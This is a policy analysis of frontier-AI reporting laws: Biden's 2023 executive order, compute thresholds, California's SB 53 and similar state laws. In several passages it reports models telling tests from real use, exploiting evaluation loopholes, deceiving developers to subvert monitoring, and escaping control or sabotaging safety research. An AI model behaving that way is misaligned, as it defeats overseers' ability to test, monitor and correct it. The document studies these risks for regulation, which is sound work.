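# Government Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI: Are They Adequate to a Catastrophic Risk?

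## What reporting requirements ask for, and what a report must do to prevent a catastrophe

A reporting requirement is a legal duty to give a government or the public specified information about an AI model, a risk or an incident. Since 2024, the European Union and several US states have placed such duties on the developers of the most capable models. Typically, a developer must publish a plan for managing severe risks and report serious incidents to an authority. Developers rarely need anyone's permission to train or release a model.

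Critics think this is far too little, given the developers' own warnings. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned in a draft share prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to a Reuters report quoted in *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an October 2026 opinion piece in Common Dreams. Even Gavin Newsom, the governor who signed California's law, said that it "does a little, not enough". Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, quotes the remark in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). Defenders of the laws mostly accept that reporting is a first step, but they disagree with the critics about how much that step is worth and how long governments can safely wait before going further.

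### Frontier models and catastrophic risk

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Which models qualify changes as AI improves, but a company needs to know in advance whether a law applies to it. Legislators therefore usually define frontier models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The amount above which a duty applies is called a compute threshold. California's law sets it at 10^26 operations, counting any later training the developer uses to refine the model (*California SB 53*, 2025, in AGORA, a database of AI legislation). A machine performing a billion billion operations per second would need a little over three years to do that many. The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on models from 10^25 operations, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary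 codes by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

Catastrophic risk also has a legal meaning, narrower than the everyday one. California law defines it as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident counts only if the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. New York and Illinois have since adopted the same figure of 50 people.

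The three main dangers behind these definitions are biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. It also cites companies' own analyses, which indicate that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools in cyberattacks. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot reliably stop it.

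The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey conducted from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The median expert put the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050 at 62%. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, put it at 70%, and the general public at 35%. For an AI-related catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, the median expert's estimate was 1% by 2050 if AI advances slowly and 5% if it advances rapidly. These estimates are judgements, with no track record of similar events to check them against. Separate estimates are still useful, because California's legal definition of "catastrophic" covers both a disaster with 60 deaths and the end of civilisation, and reporting is much better suited to the first.

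### The measures in order of strength

Governments have eight main kinds of measure to choose from. In rough order of strength:

1. Registration: a developer must tell a government that it is building or offering a covered model.
2. Published safety plans: it must also write down how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks, publish the document and follow it.
3. Incident reports: it must notify an authority of stated kinds of harm or failure, within a deadline.
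4. Outside audits: it must let an independent body test its models or check its safety measures.
5. Emergency orders: it must suspend or restrict a model when a government finds an imminent danger.
6. Licensing: it may not train, use or release a model until a government has approved the model or the developer.
7. Compute controls: buyers, owners and users of large amounts of AI computing power must keep to limits on who may have it and for what.
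8. A pause or ban: developers must halt or slow work on more capable models for a time, or never build certain systems at all.

The important difference is who decides whether to release a model. Under the measures ranked below emergency orders, the developer decides, however much it has to disclose. An emergency order lets an official overrule the developer, and under licensing the developer needs approval first. The ranking is only rough, because measures of the same type can vary greatly in strictness. A compute control can be as mild as requiring data-centre operators to know who their customers are. An emergency power can be subject to conditions, as in the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in 2026. Under that bill, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, an outside evaluator who sees a catastrophe coming alerts the Commerce Department within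 72 hours, the department takes its evidence to a federal judge, and the judge decides whether to halt the release.

Most of the requirements that legislatures have enacted are in the upper half of the list. CSIS found near-universal agreement on safety plans, risk assessment, mitigation and publication, and wide support for incident reports. Illinois made outside audits compulsory, while California and New York considered doing so but decided against it. In 2024 Newsom vetoed a Californian bill that included a power to shut models down, and New York's legislators removed from their own law a duty to hold back high-risk models. The federal government went further in June 2026, when it used export controls to cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models.

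The proposals now in dispute go beyond reporting. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", but his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls for compulsory testing, evaluators inside the companies and speed limits on AI that improves itself. Representative Greg Casar, who has co-written a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI, considers this too weak. "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control," he responded, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

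### What reporting is for

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) made the early detailed case for reporting in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*. Developers know far more about their models than outsiders do, and a government cannot respond to a danger it doesn't know about. Kolt and colleagues, a group of academics and policy researchers that included Google DeepMind staff, expected reporting to alert officials and other developers to new risks and to give policymakers the facts they need to write better rules. They also expected it to push developers to take more care, because outsiders could check their safety claims and see which companies were careless.

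These purposes work on different timescales. A warning about an attack in progress is worth little after a week, whereas evidence for a future statute can take two years to accumulate and still be useful. Reporting puts pressure on developers before anything has gone wrong, but only if someone competent reads the reports and a bad one has consequences for the company. A law can therefore serve one purpose well and another badly, and much of the argument about adequacy comes from people who have different purposes in mind.

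Kolt and colleagues proposed that developers give details of current and upcoming training runs to governments alone. Developers would share test results, descriptions of safeguards and records of incidents with governments, independent experts and rival developers, but companies would receive this information only if they contributed their own. The incident records would include near misses, which the existing public databases of AI harms did not track. The paper also warns that companies may file false or incomplete reports, that agencies may lack the capacity to interpret accurate ones, and that leaked reports could help attackers. Worst, a duty to disclose test results may lead some developers to test less thoroughly. Among the remedies the paper suggests are legal protection for companies that report in good faith, penalties for those that do not, and auditors approved by the regulator.

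Much of this programme has since become law. The EU enacted its AI Act in 2024. California's statute took effect on 1 January 2026, the date given in the law firm DWT's summary, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York and Illinois have passed laws that, like California's, require transparency, safety plans and incident reports. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three states' laws.

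*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace with Scott Singer as lead writer, is the fullest recent defence of this approach. It starts from what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma: a government that acts early may lock in rules that do not work, but waiting for proof may leave the public exposed. The report presents reporting as a way to address this dilemma. Companies, which hold most of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies check the claims. The report adds that California's law "will not, and should not, be the final chapter".

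Verification is the weak point. ARI objects that California's law contains no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. This is a serious objection to a policy of trusting and verifying, because the state must mostly trust developers to comply.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, Amodei explains that Anthropic backed transparency laws because stricter rules written in 2023 or 2024 might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. He now thinks that "the risks are clearly here" and wants mandatory outside testing, with a government power to block releases. His main example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model so good at finding software flaws that the company kept it from general release. If he is right, the case for using reports to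 gather evidence before regulating further no longer fully holds, at least for cyberattacks, but officials with the power to block releases would still need reports to warn them when to use it.

### Five steps from an event to its prevention

A report can prevent harm only if the law covers the event, someone notices it, the developer reports it in time, the recipient understands the report, and the report reaches someone with the power and the will to act.

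Reporting requirements cover less than their main definitions suggest. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey most often expected a major disaster to come from AI-introduced errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. As worded, California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out an error that blacks out a power grid, if it involves no listed crime, no help with a weapon and no loss of control over the model. The definition also seems to leave out a cyberattack that human hackers direct with a model's help. Models below the compute threshold are not covered either. Newsom gave that gap as a reason for the 2024 veto, warning that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones.

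Bengio and colleagues found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so it has become harder for developers to notice a dangerous capability, and testing can miss it. A reporting deadline doesn't help if the developer doesn't know there is anything to report.

California and Illinois generally give developers 15 days to report an incident, but only 24 hours if there is an imminent threat of death or serious injury. The EU's code of practice for these models sets deadlines ranging from two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, to 15 days. Two weeks is very slow for a team trying to contain an incident, though it is quick enough for a legislature to learn from one.

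Kolt and colleagues say the recipient of a report needs secure handling of sensitive material, technical competence, the resources and legal authority to respond, and independence. An agency can have only some of these, and authority is the scarcest. CSIS points out that no authority could have compelled Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos, and that another company might have chosen differently. An official who has the authority to halt a valuable product may still lack the will, because acting on an ambiguous report means taking a visible risk to avoid one that others can't see.

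The number of steps matters because all of them have to succeed. If each of the five steps succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain succeeds about 33% of the time (0.8^5). At 90% per step, it succeeds 59% of the time. For the chain to succeed 90% of the time, each step would have to work about 98% of the time. These numbers are illustrative, as nobody has measured the real ones, and real steps are not independent. A dramatic event, for example, is easier both to notice and to understand. Such correlation makes the whole chain more likely to succeed, but the chain can't succeed more often than its least reliable step, so with 80% at every step it can't exceed 80%.

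The same calculation shows where extra effort helps. If a whistleblower gives officials a second, independent route to the information, the chance of getting through the first three steps rises from 51% to 76%, and the chance of completing the whole chain rises from 33% to 49%. But if nobody has the power to act, the final step has no chance of success, and neither does the whole chain, however many people raise the alarm.

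### Harm that cannot be undone

A reporting chain that succeeds 33% of the time is still useful where society can learn from its accidents. Over five similar accidents, each bad but survivable, the chance that at least one of the five reports gets all the way through is about 86%, and the resulting rules can protect everyone afterwards. If the harm cannot be undone, there is only one attempt, so the chance stays at 33%. A 99% chance of stopping such an event on the first try would require each of the chain's five steps to succeed about 99.8% of the time.

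Whether reporting can prevent a catastrophe therefore depends largely on whether smaller disasters come first and resemble the large one. Some forecasters in the survey expected warning events to prompt protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. If they are right, reporting has several chances to work, but if the catastrophe itself is the first clear sign of a dangerous model, reporting has to work the first time.

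The October opinion piece in Common Dreams goes further. It argues that insurance, bonds and compensation funds cannot deal with an existential harm, because nobody could pay for it afterwards, and that the only instrument that works is regulation beforehand, through licensing, independent testing and a legal power to halt. This overstates the case a little, because a licensing office also has to notice and understand the danger, and a model that behaves well only under test can fool it too. But if officials hear nothing or cannot decide, licensing makes the model wait, whereas a reporting requirement lets it go ahead.

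Reporting can also start before any harm occurs, with test results and near misses, as Kolt and colleagues proposed. To prevent an irreversible harm, it would have to start then. But early signs are harder to handle at nearly every step. Legislators struggle to define them, developers can explain them away, and the official who acts on them has to stop a product over a harm that has not yet happened.

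## The 2023 US executive order and its computing threshold

The first federal reporting duty for AI developers applied while companies were still planning or training a model. President Joe Biden created it on 30 October 2023 by signing *Executive Order 14110* (2023). The order lasted less than 15 months. California's law still uses the order's threshold of 10^26 operations, although developers can now build very capable models without reaching it.

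### What companies had to report

The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". Companies had to describe their current and planned training runs and how they protected them from attackers. They had to say who owned and held the model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its outputs) and how they guarded them against theft. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for harmful behaviour, and describe the safeguards they had added. Separately, anyone who acquired, built or held a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

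The order defined a dual-use foundation model mainly by what it could do. The model had to have at least tens of billions of parameters (weights) and perform well, or be easily modified to do so, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model could meet the definition even if it had safeguards against misuse.

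Nobody can apply such a definition with confidence to a model that doesn't exist yet. The order therefore supplied numbers for Commerce to use until it had worked out better ones:

- for most models, more than 10^26 operations of training compute;
- for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, more than 10^23;
- for clusters, a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, with the machines in one data centre and linked at more than 100 gigabits per second.

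A cluster just large enough to be reported, running at its full theoretical speed, would take a million seconds, or about 12 days, to perform the 10^26 operations that define a covered model. At 40% of that speed, which is more realistic for a large training run, it would take about a month. In principle, then, officials would know about the cluster before anyone had used it to train a covered model.

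The duty to share test results was limited because the order did not require companies to conduct any tests. Until the government's standards institute, NIST, issued guidance on red-teaming, companies had to report any tests they had conducted on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, and a model's ability to copy itself. A company that had not looked for a dangerous capability had nothing to disclose. Kolt and colleagues warned about this perverse incentive not to test.

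The order also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report any foreign person who used their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

### What officials received and what they could do

In January 2024 the White House announced that Commerce had used the Defense Production Act to compel developers to report, including on their safety tests. In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, proposed a rule to make this reporting routine, but never finalised it. Each quarter, companies would have had to notify the bureau of any training run above 10^26 operations, or any covered cluster, that they had under way or planned for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent them questions to answer within 30 days.

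The government did not publish the companies' reports, so outsiders cannot judge how candid they were or whether officials learned anything useful. There may have been little to report about finished models. OpenAI trained GPT-4, the leading public model when Biden signed the order, on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to leaked data cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Each chip is rated at 312 trillion operations per second. Running at that speed for the full 100 days, the chips would have performed 6.7 × 10^25 operations in total, and real training runs achieve well under half the rated speed. GPT-4 was therefore below the reporting threshold.

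This was probably deliberate. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) discuss the same threshold of 10^26 operations in the Californian bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. They write that most of the bill's supporters saw it as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. No research had found that models become dangerous at that threshold.

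Officials who found something alarming in a report could ask more questions, alert other agencies or try to persuade the company to wait, but the reporting provisions gave them no power to delay a training run, demand a fix or block a release. The order addressed the early steps of the five that lead from an event to its prevention, and left the last step to whatever authority the government had under other laws.

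### Two objections and a revocation

People who wanted stronger regulation objected to this lack of any power to stop a dangerous model.

Republican politicians and industry groups made the opposite objection, that Biden had gone too far by stretching a wartime statute to supervise a commercial technology that Congress had not voted to regulate. Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the government could secure industrial supplies for national defence. The order justified using the Act by the need to "ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI".

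The administration had a reasonable case on the narrow point, because the Act lets the government demand information from companies to assess the country's industrial base, and Commerce had long used it to survey particular industries. But the critics had a point about the word "safe". A law about industrial supply is a natural basis for asking who owns how many chips, but a much less obvious one for asking whether a chatbot can help someone make a pathogen. No court settled the question while the order was in force.

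The two objections are connected. This statute probably let a president do little more than demand information, so a power to halt models would have had to come from Congress.

Donald Trump promised in his 2024 platform to repeal the order. He did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through an order rescinding many of Biden's actions, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records. The proposed quarterly rule was never finalized. In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a much larger model than GPT-4.

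A president can revoke an executive order in a day, without a hearing or a vote. A finished regulation would have been harder to undo, because an agency normally has to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons before repealing one; only Congress can repeal a statute. Easy revocation is especially harmful to a policy of gathering evidence before regulating, because the evidence has to build up over years. Here the collection stopped just as the models it was meant for began to arrive. Some tasks in Trump's 2026 AI order resemble those in Biden's, according to the Congressional Research Service, but its oversight of advanced models is voluntary.

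### How to count the operations

Besides being known in advance, training compute was for years a good guide to how capable a model would be. The usual estimate for a language model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments in the training text. The 6 comes from the way training works. To process one token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations again, which makes two plus four. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, as many now do, N counts only the ones in use.

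Training a model with one trillion parameters therefore takes 6 × 10^12 operations per token and reaches the 10^26 threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. Meta reports that its largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, a little over a third of the threshold.

The formula covers pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, but not reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model tries tasks and software rewards its successful attempts. This omission used to be harmless. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that pretraining once took about 99% of the training budget, but that by 2025 observers put the later stages at 10 to 20%, a share that is expected to grow.

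A legal definition also has to cover cases that the formula doesn't address. Developers use existing models to write training text for new ones, and a law could either count or ignore the computing used to produce that text. Training runs fail and restart from a saved copy, so some operations happen twice. If models one day keep learning while customers use them, "training" might come to include everything they do. Ball and Ramakrishnan think legislators can settle such questions, but expect states to settle them differently and companies to count their computing in ways that keep them just under the threshold.

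### How efficiency erodes the line

The more fundamental problem is that the same number of operations produces a better model every year. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a developer needs only about a sixth of the computing to match the previous year's performance. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train could be matched three years later with about 4.6 × 10^23, a 216-fold (6^3) reduction.

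A thousand Nvidia H100 chips working at 40% of their rated speed would need almost eight years to perform 10^26 operations and 13 days to perform 4.6 × 10^23. A cluster of that size has about a hundredth of the computing power at which Biden's order required a report, so the requirement to report hardware would not have covered it either.

This calculation assumes that the sixfold rate stays constant and that anyone with the chips also has the best methods. Leading companies keep many of their methods secret, so a small developer would probably lag behind. An average of benchmark scores may also be a poor guide to a particular dangerous skill. But the estimate would have to be very wrong for a fixed threshold to remain effective. Even at a threefold rate, the computing power needed to reach the same capability would fall by a factor of 27 in three years.

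Many critics of the vetoed Californian bill had expected the opposite problem, that as computing became cheaper, more ordinary companies would cross 10^26 operations and face rules meant for giants. To prevent this, the bill's sponsors added a second condition, that the training compute must have cost at least $100 million. Both problems can occur together, since a fixed threshold can cover a clumsy, expensive model while leaving out a better one that took less computing to train.

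OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in September 2024, showed how this could happen. It outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding because OpenAI had trained it with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. A paper by Microsoft researchers put its size at about 100 billion parameters, perhaps disclosing the figure by accident. A model of that size would need about 167 trillion tokens of pretraining to reach the threshold. Models like o1-mini also improve when given more time to think about a question, which measures of training compute do not capture.

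Companies kept using more compute overall, but they stopped putting all of the increase into pretraining. According to an article in Transformer, the research group Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 took less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. The article attributes the change to a chip shortage and to more efficient ways of improving models, and reports that Epoch expected pretraining compute to grow again with GPT-6.

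### Anthropic's figures for 2026

The best evidence came on 4 December 2026 from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. He disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used under 10^26 operations, and that many had used considerably less. A forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), reports a clarification from Anthropic that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

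"Most" leaves room for important exceptions. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26 operations without contradicting the statement. If they did, the threshold still covers the very largest models. But that is only a guess, and a government relying on the threshold would not be told about many of the models just behind them.

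Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the company has recommended a lower threshold of 10^25 for large developers since June 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese news report. He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes it trains models more efficiently. He also says that the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, fell outside regulation because of reliance on 10^26. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that California's law did not apply to that incident.

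Cutting the threshold tenfold would help for a while. At a sixfold gain each year, developers would offset the cut in a little over 15 months, so legislators would need to lower the threshold again in early 2028.

Some researchers have looked for a better measurement of the model itself. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that companies use pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. A lower loss means better prediction. Pachocki had in mind shared limits on how fast companies advance, but a reporting law could use the same quantity as a trigger. Kaplan replied with figures, reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, that compare the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on a general index of capability:

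| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss but very different capabilities. A limit based on loss would have applied to GPT-4.5 before it applied to o3, even though o3 is the stronger model. Kaplan prefers combining several measures, including capability scores taken after all training and direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring.

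Capability tests come closer to measuring what governments care about, and Biden's order already defined the models it covered partly by their capabilities. But the tests give results only after a model exists, when the company may already be using it internally. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a reporting trigger based on these tests would also give companies another reason not to look for dangerous capabilities.

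Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary". The report, which Newsom commissioned after his veto, advises governments to design thresholds so that both the metric and the cutoff can be changed.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose basing the requirements on a developer's spending rather than on its individual models. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The $1 billion figure is illustrative. Banks and insurers already face rules that depend on firm size, because financial products change too quickly for a regulator to approve each one.

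The main advantage of regulating companies rather than individual models is that companies change more slowly. Legislators can understand a company's budget without following disputes about reinforcement learning, and a high enough spending trigger would exempt start-ups. Since the duties apply to the whole company, they can also cover dangers that don't belong to any single model, such as a spy on the staff stealing a training method or a company running hundreds of small models together as one powerful system. It also means no one has to decide when an updated model counts as a new one. The company would report at regular intervals on any major new capability it had found, and between reports on any decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a serious risk.

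A company might try to avoid reporting by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators have long dealt with this tactic, for example by treating firms under common control as one, and that it would be easy to spot with so few companies at the frontier. This seems right for American companies, but a state would find it much harder to check the accounts of a foreign developer that has reasons to understate its spending.

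The more serious weakness is that dangerous capabilities may spread to developers who spend far less than $1 billion. The 13-day run on a thousand chips would cost about $800,000 if each chip rented for $2.50 an hour. The experiments leading up to it would cost more, but a developer could repeat both the experiments and the run many times before reaching the trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede this and say they have no very good answer. They think strict controls on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international agreement. They favour heavy spending to protect critical infrastructure against misuse.

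A law could also cover any developer that exceeds either a spending threshold or a compute threshold. The spending test would keep Anthropic and OpenAI covered however efficiently they train, and the compute test would cover a newcomer that trains one enormous model on a smaller overall budget. Neither test would cover a small group that uses published methods to reproduce what the frontier companies could do three years earlier.

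## California's frontier AI law and the state laws modelled on it

On 29 September 2025, eight months after Trump revoked Biden's order, Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53. Unlike Biden's order, it requires companies to publish their safety rules and allows the larger ones to be fined for breaking them.

### What developers must publish

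The act, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* reproduces in full, applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. Most of the duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which are those that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

According to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI listed only three models above the threshold in May 2026: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Outside estimates can miss models whose makers disclose little, but Kaplan's figures for Anthropic also suggest that the threshold leaves out many strong models. A company that has trained one model above the threshold remains a frontier developer after switching to more efficient methods, but its release and incident reports have to cover only the models that exceed the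 threshold.

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased model weights from theft, and how it responds to incidents. It must also cover the risks of using models inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days of making it.

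Whenever a frontier developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a report by the day of release. Smaller companies have to report little more than the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They can include this information in a system card, the technical document that many companies already publish with a new model.

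Companies may black out trade secrets and anything whose publication would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must keep the full text for five years. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith.

### Risks from internal use

A developer can use a powerful model internally for months before selling it. The act counts a model as deployed only when it is made available to outsiders, so internal use triggers no public report. Large developers must, however, send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and communicate to the office in writing.

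The duty to summarise assessments of internal use is the act's best chance of an early warning, because a model can escape control or sabotage safety research before any customer has used it. But the act sets no minimum for how many assessments a company conducts or how thorough they are. A company's framework must describe how it assesses internal use, and the company must carry out any tests it promises there, but it could promise little and so have little to report.

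Cal OES must keep the internal-use summaries secure and restrict them to staff who need to see them, and they are exempt from the state's public records law. Its web page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to the portal where companies submit them. The act requires officials to review developers' incident reports and lets them pass those reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but it has no equivalent provisions for the summaries. A competent official could therefore receive a worrying summary and have no instructions for handling it.

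### What counts as a critical safety incident

The act defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk, as the act defines it, materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

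A model's deception of its developer is the only incident the act makes reportable before anyone has suffered harm. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of America's most capable model, the act would not require the developer to tell California until someone was hurt. It also would not require a report if a model escaped its developer's control and caused $100 million in damage without injuring anyone, unless the model had also deceived the developer in the way the act describes. Property damage is reportable only if it meets the act's definition of catastrophic risk, which starts at $1 billion.

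The deception category is narrow too. The model must deceive its developer, rather than a user or another company, and must do so outside a test meant to provoke deception. The developer must also conclude that the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company that wanted to avoid reporting could dispute any of these conditions. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, a state official told legislators in August 2026 that the previous month's break-in at Hugging Face did not qualify.

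Developers must usually report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent danger, they must warn an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also file reports, though officials need not review them. The office must give the legislature and the governor an anonymised summary of the incidents it has reviewed. The first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

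### Whistleblowers and fines

The act's whistleblower protection is in some ways broader than its reporting duty. It covers dangers from any general-purpose model a frontier developer makes, including models below the compute threshold. An employee who reasonably believes that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the act, may tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. If the employee sues over retaliation and shows that the disclosure contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure.

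Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous disclosures and send monthly updates to anyone who makes one. Each quarter they must share the disclosures with officers and directors, except that an employee's accusation against an officer is not shared with that officer.

However, these protections apply only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct, but building a dangerous model may not be illegal.

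Only the attorney general can sue for breaches of the reporting and framework duties. The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation, which is about 17 hours' revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. The act does not define what counts as one violation, so the maximum penalty for a long breach might be $1 million or several million. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a model above the threshold must report incidents, but faces no fine under this clause if it fails to.

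### How the law became weaker

In 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, proposed a much stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have regulated how companies built and released their models. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, describes both bills. Under SB 1047, a developer would have needed a safety protocol, cybersecurity protections and the ability to shut the whole system down before training a covered model. The bill would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, required outside audits, and created a state board that could update the list of models covered. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to assess whether a customer intended to train such a model.

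The fines would also have been larger, up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model and 30% for a repeat offence. Since the bill covered models whose training compute cost more than $100 million, the maximum fine for a first offence would have been at least $10 million. The attorney general could also have asked a court to order a developer to stop. CSIS notes that European legislators never considered requiring a shutdown capability or imposing duties on computing providers, despite the EU's reputation for strict regulation.

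OpenAI's leaders opposed the bill, and eight Californian members of Congress wrote to Newsom that the concerns behind it were "hypothetical". Besides citing the danger from smaller models, Newsom objected in his veto message that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and said that rules should be based on evidence about how AI systems were developing. The objection about settings applies better to a biased hiring tool than to a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because that danger comes from what the model can do, whoever its usual customers are. The demand for evidence was a stronger objection, and it led Newsom to commission the report by Bommasani and colleagues on which Wiener based SB 53.

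The new bill lost some of its own force late in the process. Amendments dated 5 September 2025 made these changes, among others:

| Provision | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Revenue of a large developer | $100 million | $500 million |
| Independent audits | Compulsory from 2030 | None |
| Critical safety incidents | Some required no actual harm | All but deception of the developer require harm |
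| Risk assessments for internal use | Public disclosure | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Changes to who is covered | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, after yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
| Whistleblower protection | Included contractors | Employees only |

The Assembly passed the amended bill a week later. The committee's analysis cautioned that some supporters and opponents might not have had time to revise their positions. One amendment did make the bill stricter by lowering the number of deaths or serious injuries in the definition of catastrophic risk from 100 to 50.

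The change to the incident categories may matter more than the loss of the audits, which has attracted the most criticism. Audits happen at intervals, and the first would not have taken place until 2030. The duty to report stolen weights even if no one had yet used them to hurt people would have applied from 1 January 2026, and officials would have learned of a theft while they might still have been able to limit the damage.

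### The case for starting with disclosure

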